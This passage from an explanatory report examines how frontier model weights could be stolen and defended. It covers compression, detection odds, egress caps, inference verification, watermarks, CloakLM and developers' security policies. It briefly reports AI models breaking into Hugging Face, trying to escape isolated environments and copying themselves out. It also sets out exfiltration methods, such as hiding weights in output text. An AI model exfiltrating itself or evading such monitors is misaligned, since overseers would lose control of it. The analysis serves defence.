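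Brown and colleagues give different figures for where quality collapses in their own tests of small models. In the text, they put the sharp drop at around 0.1 bits per weight, but in the caption to the graph that the text refers to, they put it at 0.5 to 0.6 bits for the smallest model and call the trend less clear for larger ones.

Some evidence supports their suggestion that large models are easier to compress. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024) found that, for a fixed amount of training data, compression damages larger models less, and that more training data increases the damage. Qwen2-1.5B was trained on an unusually large amount of data for its size, about 4,700 tokens per weight. A frontier model trained on far fewer tokens per weight might therefore be damaged less by compression.

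### Losses that MMLU can miss

Brown and colleagues also measured how well the compressed models predicted ordinary web text. At 1.15 bits per weight, Qwen2-1.5B's average loss, a measure of prediction error, rose from 3.28 to 3.69, so it gave the correct next token about a third less probability on average. Its MMLU score had barely changed. At 2.03 bits per weight, the loss was 3.33 after the same repair training, so compression caused most of the increase.

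Someone who steals a frontier model probably wants it for hard problems, such as finding software flaws, and quantization may reduce performance on these more than on exam questions. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (2026) compared models at 4 and 3 bits per weight and found larger losses on reasoning tests than on general ones. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025) found greater losses on harder tasks and in reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning, which developers now use widely.

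Compression can make a model much less accurate. In *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026), one model's score on a mathematics test fell from 85.6% to 47.0% when its weights were compressed to 3 bits each. It also wrote 4.5 times as much text per problem, which would make a stolen copy more expensive to run. A different compression method kept the score at 71.6%, and a model with 14 billion weights lost only four points on average across the tests.

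These reasoning studies didn't try to repair the models with further training, which a thief could do. But training on ordinary text might not restore skills that the developer created through reinforcement learning, and repeating the reinforcement learning could be expensive. Nobody has published a test of a large reasoning model compressed to around 1 bit and then repaired, which would be the most direct evidence of what a thief could gain.

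### The chance of detection

The assumed detection risk of 0.1% a day means that half of all thefts would remain undetected for 693 days. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, gives real figures from investigations by Mandiant, Google's security consultancy. The median intrusion in 2025 lasted 14 days before detection, and the median espionage case lasted 122. Intruders using one backdoor, BRICKSTORM, stayed hidden for nearly 400 days. Treating each of these as a median and assuming a constant daily risk gives the following chances of stealing the model at 32-fold compression:

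| Median time to detection | Daily risk | Text only (188 days) | With images (3.7 days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days (all intrusions) | 4.8% | 0.01% | 83% |
| 122 days (espionage) | 0.57% | 34% | 98% |
| 400 days (BRICKSTORM) | 0.17% | 72% | 99% |
| 693 days (Brown and colleagues) | 0.1% | 83% | 99.6% |

A text-only theft therefore looks much less promising at the usual speed of detection than in the original calculation. Mandiant's figures leave out undiscovered intrusions, so the true detection times are probably longer. But few of the intruders it counted had to keep sending data out for six months. Detection also doesn't guarantee that the developer will stop the theft, because staff may misjudge an alert, as OpenAI's did before the Hugging Face break-in.

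A constant daily risk also ignores how much data the thief sends. Brown and colleagues acknowledge this, and *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) found that the chance of catching a careful attacker varies with the rate of leakage. Suppose instead that the daily risk is proportional to the amount sent that day, r, so that p = k × r for some constant k. Since T = M × c ÷ r, the chance of success for small p is roughly:

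(1 − p)^T ≈ e^(−p × T) = e^(−k × M × c)

The rate, r, cancels out because sending data faster shortens the theft but raises the daily risk by the same factor. Using more accounts or images therefore no longer improves the thief's chances. If the risk is 0.1% a day at the text-only rate, a compressed theft has about an 83% chance of success with or without images. Compression still helps because it reduces the total amount of data.

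The calculation leaves out the risk that compressing the weights will expose the theft. The attacker has to compress them on the developer's servers before sending them, and unusual processor or memory use could reveal the theft. Brown and colleagues suggest that processing the weights in small pieces could reduce this risk, but they didn't test how well a developer would detect this method.

### What compression does to limits and lead times

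Compression weakens any limit set as a share of the file's size. RAND's suggested cap for SL4, 5% of the size per year, would allow 180 gigabytes a year to leave for the uncompressed 3.6-terabyte model. At 0.5 bits per weight, the whole model takes up 112.5 gigabytes, so a thief who could use the full allowance could take it out in seven and a half months. A developer that bases the limit on the smallest useful copy would have to set it much lower.

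Even a successful text-only theft might bring the thief little. If replacement costs halve every eight months, a model worth $1 billion when the theft began would be worth about $590 million after 188 days. The model in this scenario is also already on sale, so by the time the thief had the last piece, a free and undamaged open-weight model might be just as good. A theft that took 3.7 days would preserve nearly the whole lead, so the untested assumptions about images matter more to a developer than the better-supported ones about text.

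## Experiments on defences against slow exfiltration

An egress limit is another name for a cap on outgoing data, such as RAND suggests for SL3 and SL4. Without one, a theft can be over in minutes. A connection of 10 gigabits per second would carry out the 900-gigabyte model from the earlier examples in:

900 gigabytes × 8 ÷ 10 gigabits per second = 720 seconds, or 12 minutes

A cap on outgoing data limits how much any attack over the network can steal, including attacks nobody has thought of. If only 10 gigabytes can leave, an attacker can steal at most 10 gigabytes that way.

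A developer that sells access to its model can't cap outgoing data below the volume of its answers to customers. OpenAI generated 100 billion words a day in early 2024, which is about 600 gigabytes of plain text. If an attacker could replace all of that text with weights, they could copy out the whole model in a day and a half. In practice, customers would notice gibberish, so an attacker could use only part of the traffic.

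### Making the customer traffic smaller

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research made a detailed case for upload limits in 2024. He compared the size of a model with everything it would write during its working life. Under a common rule for efficient training, a developer uses about 20 tokens of text per weight. Greenblatt reasoned that a company's best model would probably not generate vastly more tokens than that, because a company expecting much heavier use would have spent more on training. He also thought that compression might, with luck, shrink each outgoing token to 0.1 bits. If the model generates as many tokens as it was trained on, its total output is:

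20 tokens per weight × 0.1 bits per token = 2 bits per weight

A copy at 4 bits per weight would be twice the size of the model's output, so even an attacker who controlled every answer could not get the whole copy out. But a copy at 0.5 bits per weight, the level Brown and colleagues assume, would take up only a quarter of the output. Greenblatt also allowed that a model might generate ten or a hundred times as many tokens as it saw in training.

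The compression relies on a weaker model that the developer could accept losing. One copy runs inside the protected data centre and another outside. The strong model writes the answer inside the data centre, and the weak model there predicts each token. A token to which the weak model assigned probability p takes about −log₂ p bits to send, so a token assigned 90% takes 0.15 bits and one assigned 1% takes 6.6 bits. The copy outside makes the same predictions and uses the bits it receives to rebuild the text.

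Greenblatt suggested further ways to reduce the data leaving the facility. Customers' prompts, rejected drafts and most of the model's hidden reasoning never need to be sent out. Staff who use the model heavily could work in a neighbouring facility under the same cap. He put the chance that upload limits could cheaply rule out theft over the network at about 25%, and the chance that they would at least be a useful line of defence at about 60%. He is not a security expert, and he noted that the answer depends on usage figures that only the developers have.

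Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, measured how far chatbot text can shrink. With a small open model making the predictions, real conversations shrank to 18% of their original size. Add-ons trained on particular topics halved that to 9%. Applied to OpenAI's output in early 2024, about 133 billion tokens a day at 15 bits each, the better figure gives:

133 billion × 15 bits × 0.09 ≈ 180 billion bits, or 22 gigabytes a day

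With a cap at that level, the 900-gigabyte model would take at least 40 days to exfiltrate instead of a day and a half, and a 112.5-gigabyte copy would take five. The result is a large improvement, but at 1.35 bits per token it is over 13 times the figure Greenblatt had hoped for. Asking the model to rewrite its answers more concisely helped further, cutting the text to under 4% of its original size on competition mathematics.

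The researchers also tried a much stricter limit. A small model, Claude Haiku, wrote an answer and then put ten yes-or-no questions to a larger one, Claude Opus, whose replies totalled 10 bits. On easier tests, this corrected 23% to 72% of the problems that Opus could solve and Haiku could not. On harder tests, it corrected 7% to 38%. Most of the gain came from Haiku checking its own work. On a programming test, Haiku corrected 36.4% of the failed problems when it answered its own questions, compared with 37.9% when Opus answered them. Opus was also given the correct solutions, which would not be possible in a real service. A company could therefore use this kind of compression on ordinary text much sooner than it could replace its best model's answers with ten bits.

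### Inference verification

An attacker on the server can still hide weights in the text that leaves it. Karvonen's *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* (2024) proposed checking how surprising the outgoing text is to a language model. Such a filter would catch gibberish, but an attacker who chooses only among plausible words could get past it.

In November 2025 Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues tested a stricter check that leaves the attacker very little choice. A computer's random choices come from a formula that starts with a number called a seed, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. Anyone who knows the seed, the prompt and the model can therefore work out which token should come next. The check has four steps:

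1. The API server records each prompt and answer, along with the seed and the version of the model.
2. A separate, trusted server picks some of these records at random.
3. It runs the prompt and the answer through its own copy of the model in one parallel pass, which uses the hardware more efficiently than generating the answer again.
4. For each token, it estimates how likely an honest server would have been to choose it with that seed. It flags the unlikely ones.

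Suppose the model gives "mat" a probability of 60%, "rug" 30% and "sofa" 10%. One common method of choosing the next word assigns "mat" the numbers from 0 to 0.6, "rug" those from 0.6 to 0.9 and "sofa" the rest up to 1. If the seed gives 0.3, the next word has to be "mat". Any of the three words would look normal to someone who didn't know the seed, so an attacker could send data through the choice of word.

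Suppose the seed gives 0.5999. Computers round off as they add, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). The order of addition depends on the type of chip and on how many requests it is handling. Another uncompromised machine might therefore calculate that "mat" ends at 0.5998, and choose "rug". The checking server has to accept both words, which lets an attacker send one bit by choosing between them. The experiments drew tokens in a different way, but near-ties cause the same problem.

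More than 98% of tokens came out the same when the researchers repeated a calculation with the same seed. If each of the other 2% allowed two choices, an attacker could send 0.02 bits per token, compared with about 17 bits if any token were allowed.

### How much an attacker could still send

The researchers had four open models, with 3 billion to 30 billion weights, answer 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations in up to 500 tokens each. They counted how many tokens the check would have accepted at each position, without staging an attack. This count sets an upper limit on what any attacker could send unnoticed. For the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the limit was below 0.5% of the theoretical maximum, with a false-positive rate below 0.01%. Prompts of up to 12,000 tokens made the results slightly worse.

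A false-positive rate of 0.01% means that the check wrongly flags one honest token in 10,000. For an answer of 500 tokens, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

A company serving millions of answers a day couldn't investigate every flag, but it could have the model write a flagged answer again or look for accounts with unusually many flags. The rate also leaves out tokens in a milder category, "suspicious", which covers those that don't fit the seed but that the model ranked highly. In the main results, up to 0.5% of tokens could fall into that category.

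Cutting the usable share to 0.5% makes a theft take at least 200 times as long. One of the researchers' examples gives the model's size in gigabits but the daily limit in gigabytes. If both are in gigabytes, stealing a 1,000-gigabyte model at 800 gigabytes a day would take 1.25 days without the check and 250 days with it.

However, the 200-fold figure assumes that the attacker would otherwise fill every token with stolen data, which would produce gibberish. The attacker in the scenario of Brown and colleagues already hides only about 4.8 bits in each word. Against that attacker, the slowdown is:

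0.5% × 17 bits per token × 1.33 tokens per word ≈ 0.113 bits per word

4.8 ÷ 0.113 ≈ 42

The text-only theft that took 188 days would then take about 7,900 days, or nearly 22 years. Even if the check worked ten times worse in practice, the theft would still take over two years.

The check might well work worse in practice. An attacker could search for prompts that produce many near-ties, and the researchers don't know how much this would help. A commercial service may also be less predictable than a laboratory. When the researchers sent OpenAI's 4o-mini the same prompt and seed 1,000 times, the answers diverged at about 5% of the points where they could have, compared with 0.2% for a Llama model on the researchers' own machines. Many providers also speed up their service by having a small model draft tokens for the large one to accept or reject, and the check would have to be adapted to this.

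### What the check has to trust

The method assumes that an attacker who has taken over the inference server cannot tamper with the checking server or the records, or predict which answers the checking server will pick. The researchers suggest isolating the checking server, possibly with no outside connection. This is easier than isolating the main service because the checking server needs to look at only a small sample of answers. If 1% of answers carried stolen data, 460 random checks would have a 99% chance of including at least one.

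The attacker must also be unable to choose the seeds. Otherwise, they could pick seeds that lead to useful tokens, and every token would pass the check. The paper is inconsistent on this point. Outsiders can set the seed in its description of the attacker, but an appendix assumes that nobody can influence it. The researchers advise companies not to let customers set seeds, which some APIs have allowed.

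The check covers only the text of the answers. An attacker could still use the timing of messages, a developer's account or a poorly guarded backup, or walk out with a hard drive. An attacker who stays below the threshold can also keep extracting weights until someone finds the original break-in.

*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* (2026) applies the same principle to agreements that restrict what AI computers may be used for. All traffic would pass through the inspecting side's equipment, and the operator would have to show that randomly chosen outputs came from permitted work. The more exactly the outputs can be predicted from permitted work, the less room the operator has to smuggle out the results of anything else.

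### Making the weights harder to compress or piece together

Brown and colleagues tested three defences that change the weights, one of which makes them harder to compress. Compression exploits patterns, so the researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on another 100 million tokens while penalising correlations between the rows of its weight tables. This made the weights 3% to 10% harder to compress, though the measurements were noisy. If a thief's file became 10% larger, the 188-day theft would take 207 days and its chance of success would fall from 83% to 81%, which would hardly justify changing a frontier model.

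Another defence, which Buck Shlegeris proposed in 2023, keeps changing the weights while leaving the model's behaviour the same. This is possible because some weights matter only in combination. In ordinary arithmetic, 6 × 4 and 3 × 8 both make 24, but a thief who copied the 6 before a change and the 8 after it would get 48. In a language model, two tables called W_Q and W_K work together in a similar way. For any table O that has an inverse, the server can replace them with:

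W_Q′ = O⁻ᵀ W_Q and W_K′ = O W_K

The product W_Qᵀ W_K, which the model uses, stays the same. If the server regularly switches to a new O, pieces of the file exfiltrated at different times no longer fit together.

An attacker can get round this by using the product, which never changes. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, breaks the product down in a consistent way, and the attacker can use the result to bring each stolen piece closer to a common form. Brown and colleagues tried this on one layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, inserted the realigned layer into a smaller model, and needed only tens of training steps to make it useful again. Restoring all the layers at once was much harder, so the experiment doesn't prove that an attacker could rebuild a whole model with so little training. The researchers suggest restoring the layers one by one.

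The changes may still force the attacker to run extra calculations on the developer's server, where somebody might notice. But an attacker with enough hidden storage could save one complete, compressed copy on a compromised machine and send it out slowly, so that later changes to the live model would make no difference. Adding noise to the weights made realignment less accurate but lowered the model's MMLU score by 6%, and Brown and colleagues thought a skilled attacker could filter the noise out.

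### Watermarks that identify a stolen copy

The third defence helps only after a theft. Brown and colleagues hid a 128-bit message in one layer of a model to record when and where that copy was in use. They spread the message across randomly chosen weights and added an error-correcting code so it would stay readable if some bits changed. The calculation took a tenth of a second on one A100 chip, so a company could give every server its own message and update it often.

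The message survived further training on 1.2 million tokens. Fewer than 3% of its raw bits were wrong, and the error-correcting code fixed them all. This was a mild test, because repairing a compressed copy of a similar model took more than 800 times as many tokens. Brown and colleagues report no test of whether the message survives such compression and repair, even though the thief they imagine would do both. They also did not test it against someone deliberately trying to remove it.

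The owner needs the stolen weights to read the mark. The mark would work well in a case like the Mistral leak, where the files were public, but would be useless against an intelligence service that never shows anyone its copy. A rival that sells access to a stolen model would not reveal the weights either, although a court might order it to hand them over.

A mark might also deter an employee or customer who was thinking of leaking the weights, if they knew that their copy had one.

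### CloakLM and attacks on the hardware

Developers often run their models on rented machines in other companies' data centres. Jain and colleagues designed CloakLM for attackers who can reach these machines without going through the developer's software. They might control another customer's machine, use an AI chip connected to the same network, or attach a device to the wires between a machine's main processor and its AI chip.

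These attackers see only raw data, with no labels to say which part of the model it belongs to. On an ordinary server they can often work this out, because the software loads the layers in order and stores each one in a continuous block of memory. CloakLM makes this harder in three ways:

- It fills the connection between the main processor and the AI chip with meaningless traffic, which slows down any copying over that route.
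- It loads the layers in random order.
- It scatters the weights across the chip's memory in pieces of 2 megabytes, and can reshuffle them while the model is running.

The developer's software keeps a map of where everything is, so the model works as before. Jain and colleagues tested the system on models with 8 billion to 30 billion weights. The extra traffic added about 1.1 seconds of loading time per gigabyte, and each reshuffle took about 1.5 seconds per chip. Reshuffling did not slow the models' answers as long as it was infrequent, roughly once every 1,500 steps.

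In one experiment, the researchers copied a chip's memory and tried to reassemble the model by testing different orders of the pieces. Without CloakLM, they rebuilt up to 11 gigabytes of a model in about eight hours. With CloakLM, they could not rebuild anything larger than 64 megabytes in the same time, because 64 megabytes makes 32 pieces, which can be ordered in about 2.6 × 10³⁵ ways.

A better attacker would look for clues to the order of the pieces instead of trying every possible order. The weights inside each piece are unchanged and unencrypted, and pieces of the same layer may share statistical patterns that show where they belong. A model based on a public one would be even easier to reassemble, because the attacker could compare the pieces with the public model. Jain and colleagues did not test such attacks, and they accept that determined attackers may eventually get around the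 system.

Their other experiment simulated a device that records the data travelling to the chip. Shuffling the layers cut the accuracy of the reconstructed model from about 90% to about 50%, which is no better than guessing between two options. But that model was a small classifier, not a language model, and the researchers replayed recorded transfers instead of tapping real wires.

CloakLM offers no protection once an attacker controls the server, because the attacker can then read the map. The 2025 verification paper and Brown and colleagues both assume such an attacker, so CloakLM can't replace the other defences. Its purpose is closer to that of confidential computing, and its designers intend the two to be used together.

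### Preventing, slowing, detecting and tracing

| Defence | Main effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Egress limit | Slows theft over the network | Must leave room for customers' traffic |
| Inference verification | Detects crude hiding and slows careful hiding | Covers only text, and needs trusted records and seeds |
| Compression-resistant weights | Slows theft by a few per cent | The gain is too small to matter |
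| Constantly changing weights | Makes pieces harder to combine | An attacker can realign them or save a full copy first |
| Watermark | Traces a copy after the theft | Needs access to the copy, and deliberate removal is untested |
| CloakLM | Hinders the rebuilding of a model from raw memory | Fails if the attacker controls the server |

None of these defences makes theft impossible, but slowing it enough has much the same effect. In the earlier invented example, training a replacement became cheaper than stealing a model after about 27 months (820 days). With an egress limit and inference verification, the text-only theft would take about 7,900 days. To finish within 27 months, the thief would need nearly ten times as many accounts, or almost 2 million. That is about 2% of the service's users in the scenario, and Brown and colleagues thought that controlling more than 0.2% would attract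 attention.

The same thief could avoid most of this delay by hiding the weights in images, which the verification experiments didn't cover. A developer could prevent this by generating images on separate machines, since verification could also cover the short text instructions that the language model sends to those machines.

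## What developers say they have done, and what the law asks of them

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, published in May 2025 when the company released Claude Opus 4, is one of the most detailed public accounts of how a frontier developer protects its weights. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is Anthropic's own standard and does not correspond to RAND's SL3.

### Anthropic's controls

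Anthropic counted more than 100 new security controls and described four in some detail.

The first controls access to the weights. An employee who needs them must log in with a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. An attacker who has taken over one account would still have to deceive a second person or find a flaw in the approval system, but two employees working together could get through.

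The second is a list of approved software. Staff computers can't run anything else, which stops less sophisticated malware. The list would probably do less against a supply-chain attack like the one through TanStack that reached OpenAI, because malicious code can run inside an approved program.

The third is stricter review of changes to sensitive code. Programmers must sign their changes cryptographically, and some changes need extra reviewers. Claude helps review routine changes, so the company relies partly on a model to protect the systems that hold its models.

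The fourth is a set of limits on outgoing data, which Anthropic called preliminary. At first they helped mainly by making the company find out how data was leaving its systems. Anthropic hoped to lower the limits until a thief would find it very hard to get a whole model out unnoticed. It did not publish the limits, so outsiders can't calculate how long a theft would take.

Anthropic's website (Anthropic, 2026) also still has a plan from October 2024 that includes planting fake model weights as bait and regularly sweeping the company's premises for listening devices. Employees have no reason to open the fake weights, so any alarm they trigger is likely to be genuine.

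### Whom the standard leaves out

Anthropic aimed to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Its list of attackers shows what "most" means.

| Covered by ASL-3 | Not covered |
|---|---|
| Activist hackers, criminal groups and terrorists | About ten non-state groups with state-level resources and the ability to build new attacks from zero-days |
| Corporate espionage teams | State programmes that target Anthropic specifically |
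| State programmes that attack many targets with known methods | Insiders working for a state |
| Employees with no access to systems that process the weights | Employees who have such access or can request it |

Anthropic calls the employees in the last row on the right "sophisticated insiders", although it defines them by their access, not their skill. On 14 May 2025, about a week before it released its first ASL-3 model, Anthropic widened the standard's exclusion, which had previously covered only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

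The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the reason. The company's main concern at this level was that many people with basic scientific training might get help with chemical or biological weapons. It thought they were more likely to get that help through a jailbreak, meaning prompting that defeats a model's safeguards, than through theft. It also thought the few employees able to steal the model would not change the risk much.

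That argument is fair for an employee who keeps the copy but weaker for one who publishes it, since a single upload would give everyone a model whose safeguards they could remove.

The exclusion also affects protection against outsiders, because criminals often break in by taking over an employee's account. If that employee can request access to the weights, an attacker covered by the standard can use the account of someone the standard excludes. The second person's approval is then one of the main obstacles to the theft.

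### Are a cloud company's staff insiders?

Anthropic runs Claude partly in data centres that belong to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which also develop AI models. In November 2025 Oliver Habryka, who heads the non-profit Lightcone Infrastructure, argued that this arrangement broke Anthropic's promise. His argument had four steps:

1. Anthropic had promised protection against corporate espionage teams, and made no exception for those of its cloud providers.
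2. Claude's weights are on machines in many of these companies' ordinary data centres.
3. A team with a senior executive's backing could reach the machines and alter the access logs.
4. A competent team with unlimited physical access could read the weights from a running machine.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 to all its deployments, including those in the cloud, and had made no exceptions. He said he couldn't discuss particular partnerships, but the 2025 report requires partners to have equivalent controls, including insider protections, access approval and audit logs.

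Holden Karnofsky, who works on the policy at Anthropic, gave a different answer. He said Habryka's scenario was outside the policy's scope because the policy excludes sophisticated insiders. He considers people at a partner company with authorised access to be such insiders, since protecting against them raises many of the same problems as protecting against employees.

Habryka thought almost any reader would take "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own staff. The policy defined sophisticated insiders by their access to "systems that process model weights", which could include anyone able to log in to, or walk up to, the right server. Habryka estimated that this definition would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people, rather than the 50 to 100 he had expected.

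Karnofsky then explained that he had meant people with authorised access to the weights themselves. He thought fewer of them worked at partner companies than at Anthropic. But under this narrower definition, the standard again requires Anthropic to be well protected against cloud staff without that access. Karnofsky guessed they would find it quite difficult to take the weights, though he wasn't confident.

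Anthropic kept its promise if the broad definition applies, but that promise was weaker than many readers thought. The narrow definition makes the promise stronger, and whether Anthropic kept it then depends on how secure the cloud providers' machines are.

A participant in the discussion pointed to Amazon's Nitro System, which is designed to keep Amazon's staff out of customers' data. The security company NCC Group reviewed the design and found no gaps that would undermine this claim. The counter-argument was that people who can physically tamper with hardware have a long history of defeating its protections. TEE.fail, the attack that reads encrypted data on its way to a server's memory, had appeared a month earlier. It doesn't prove that anyone could take Claude's weights from a Nitro machine, but a design that keeps out administrators may not stop someone who attaches a device to the wiring.

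Habryka did not think that such a theft was likely. He put the chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worthwhile within a year at about 6%. To show how it might become tempting, he imagined a company with 30% of its market value depending on having the best model. Suppose that stealing a rival's weights made this 10 percentage points more likely, with a 10% chance of getting caught:

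Gain: 30% × 10% = 3% of the company's value

Loss at which the theft stops paying: 3% ÷ 10% = 30% of the company's value

A cloud provider caught stealing a customer's model weights might well lose more than it gained, because its other customers would have reason to leave. Its executives could also go to prison. Amazon and Google have another reason not to steal Anthropic's weights, since both own stakes in the company.

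Karnofsky said he would push for clearer wording in the next version of the policy. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the current version no longer lists the attackers that Anthropic's security must stop.

### What Anthropic promises now

Version 3.4 of the policy took effect on 8 July 2026. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its competitors do from what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do.

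It promises to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections whatever other developers do. It recommends that the industry adopt security roughly in line with RAND's SL4 once models can replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, or can automate AI research. It doesn't commit to reaching SL4 alone, arguing that a developer that stopped to improve its protections while others carried on could leave the least careful companies in the lead.

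There are two main exceptions. If Anthropic has a model that can automate AI research and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk. It will also delay if all its competitors with such models have strong protections that it does not yet match. Both conditions depend on what Anthropic knows about other companies' secret work.

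Anthropic's published safety roadmap sets a date of 1 July 2027 for most items on a list of major security improvements. But the company considers it plausible that its models will automate research as early as the beginning of 2027, and these general improvements are not among the goals it expects to have largely met by then. On these dates, a model for which Anthropic recommends SL4 could exist months before the company finishes the improvements, and it has not said that they would amount to SL4.

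Isolation from outside networks is a central part of RAND's SL4 and SL5. In May 2025 Anthropic described its limits on outgoing data as a step towards isolated networks, which it thought might eventually be necessary. A year later it doubted that such networks were feasible within one to two years. Its two long-term security projects are a mock-up of a secure research environment and "provable inference". In May 2026 it postponed the first phase of this work to September so that staff could focus on general improvements.

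Anthropic took a more costly step when it put off training its next model from November to January, partly for security. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the decision. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he may extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress by January.

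Delaying the start of training makes more sense for security than delaying the release, because once a run is under way, every checkpoint is a model that someone could steal. The delay is also better evidence of commitment than a written policy, because Anthropic loses time in a race where, by Amodei's account, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But outsiders can't see what the company is improving, and one commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have had other work for its chips during those weeks anyway.

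### What the other developers disclose

OpenAI's nearest equivalent to Anthropic's 2025 report is its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements. The company encrypts unreleased weights in storage and in transit, requires several people to approve access, and logs that access. It limits how fast anyone can draw on the weights through internal tools. It also screens staff, looks for unusual activity, and by default restricts what a running model can send out.

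These measures resemble Anthropic's, but OpenAI does not say which attackers they should stop, and this makes its framework harder to criticise. Habryka could accuse Anthropic of breaking a promise only because Anthropic had written down which attackers it meant.

In November 2026 OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described further safeguards. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) summarises them. They mainly concern the company's own models, which had broken into Hugging Face that July. OpenAI now trains models without live internet access and has teams of models try to escape from their isolated environments. If one of its most capable research models reaches the internet, an automated system alerts security staff and pauses the work. A central control system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

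On the 10-gigabit connection from the earlier example, 35 seconds would be enough to send:

35 × 10 ÷ 8 ≈ 44 gigabytes, or about 5% of a 900-gigabyte model

A model that tried to copy itself out would therefore fail to copy most of the file if the order came at once. But the 35 seconds start with the order, which can't be given until people or monitors notice the transfer. The system also works by stopping a model's output, so it would not necessarily stop a human thief copying the file by other means.

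Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also lists weight security among the measures that could block harmful actions by the company's own models. Both companies now treat their models as possible insider threats.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, in its 2025 versions, uses RAND's security levels. It recommends SL2 for models that could give serious help with weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for those that could greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for those that could automate it. These are recommendations for models with particular abilities, so they don't show which level Google has reached.

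Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 has no such scale. If a model posed a critical risk, Meta would stop development, restrict access to a few experts, and protect the model from theft as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. Meta itself would decide how much protection was commercially practicable.

In its August 2025 risk management framework, xAI stated that its security was already sufficient to stop a motivated non-state attacker from stealing critical information about its models. This claim is stronger than Anthropic's because it makes no exception for the most capable non-state groups. xAI published much less than Anthropic about the controls behind its claim.

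### Outside estimates of the level reached

Few outsiders have tried to place companies on RAND's scale. *AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, is a forecast by well-informed people that describes a fictional leading American developer in early 2026. The company has about 3,000 employees, is at SL2 and is working towards SL3. It has barely begun to build defences against states.

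Anthropic's own disclosures allow a more direct comparison with RAND's requirements for SL3.

| RAND's SL3 | Anthropic's disclosures, mostly from May 2025 |
|---|---|
| Security team of two dozen people or 5% of staff, whichever is more | 5.2% of staff, including "security-adjacent" roles |
| Authorised staff can't read the weights directly | Temporary access with a second person's approval; a 2024 plan for research tools without direct access |
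| Several people, including a senior executive, approve a full copy | Not specified |
| Two independent layers of defence, each tested separately | Outside experts test the defences; number of independent layers not given |
| Stops insiders as well as criminal syndicates | Excludes insiders with access to systems that process the weights |

On this evidence, Anthropic was beyond SL2 in some respects in May 2025 but had not shown that it met SL3. It has had a year and a half to improve since then, and it may have had protections it didn't mention.

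A company's security level can also fall without any change to its defences. Now that AI models can break into hardened networks cheaply, controls that would have stopped a criminal group in 2024 may not stop the same group today. Anthropic acknowledges in its roadmap that it can't guarantee how effective its defences will be against future attackers.

### What the law requires

Most of the duties in California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, apply to companies that develop very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each company must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it secures unreleased weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". Unreleased weights should include those of a model like Claude, which customers can use but not download.

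The law sets no minimum standard for that security. A company with weak protections can comply if it describes them honestly and keeps to the description. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about whether the company is following its framework, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. So a claim about security in one of these frameworks deserves more trust than the same claim in a blog post, although the maximum penalty for each violation is only 0.2% of the cost of a $500 million training run.

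SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. Unauthorised access to weights, or their exfiltration, counts as such an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A company that discovered that a foreign intelligence service had copied its model and was quietly using it would not have to report the theft alone under this rule.

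New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. Under the version that legislators passed in June 2025, developers had to report a theft of weights if it provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. If New York uses California's definition of an incident, the shorter deadline will do little to reveal secret thefts.

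*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), calls Illinois's SB 315 the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028 and will add a check on what developers say. An auditor can examine security measures that would be dangerous to publish, but how much an audit reveals about the security of weights will depend on how thoroughly the auditor tests those measures.

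The European Union has the most specific rules. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure adequate cybersecurity for those models and the machines they run on. The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Companies that sign it must specify the kinds of attackers they intend to stop, including insiders and outside groups that don't work for a state, and choose protections to match.

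An appendix to the code lists measures for unreleased weights. Companies should keep a register of every device and location with a copy, which would help with the forgotten copies RAND warned about. They should also encrypt the weights, review access at least every six months, and guard against models that try to exfiltrate themselves. Companies can use other measures that achieve the same aims. The headings in the security section of OpenAI's framework closely follow those in the appendix, so the code has probably influenced what OpenAI discloses.

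The code also gives companies five days to make an initial report of a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model, explicitly including the exfiltration of weights. The code's security duties don't apply to a model that is less capable than one anybody can already download, since stealing such a model would give the thief little.

Signing the code is voluntary. By August 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had signed all of it, xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta had refused. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the AI Act and show in another way that their security is adequate.

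### The export control of January 2025

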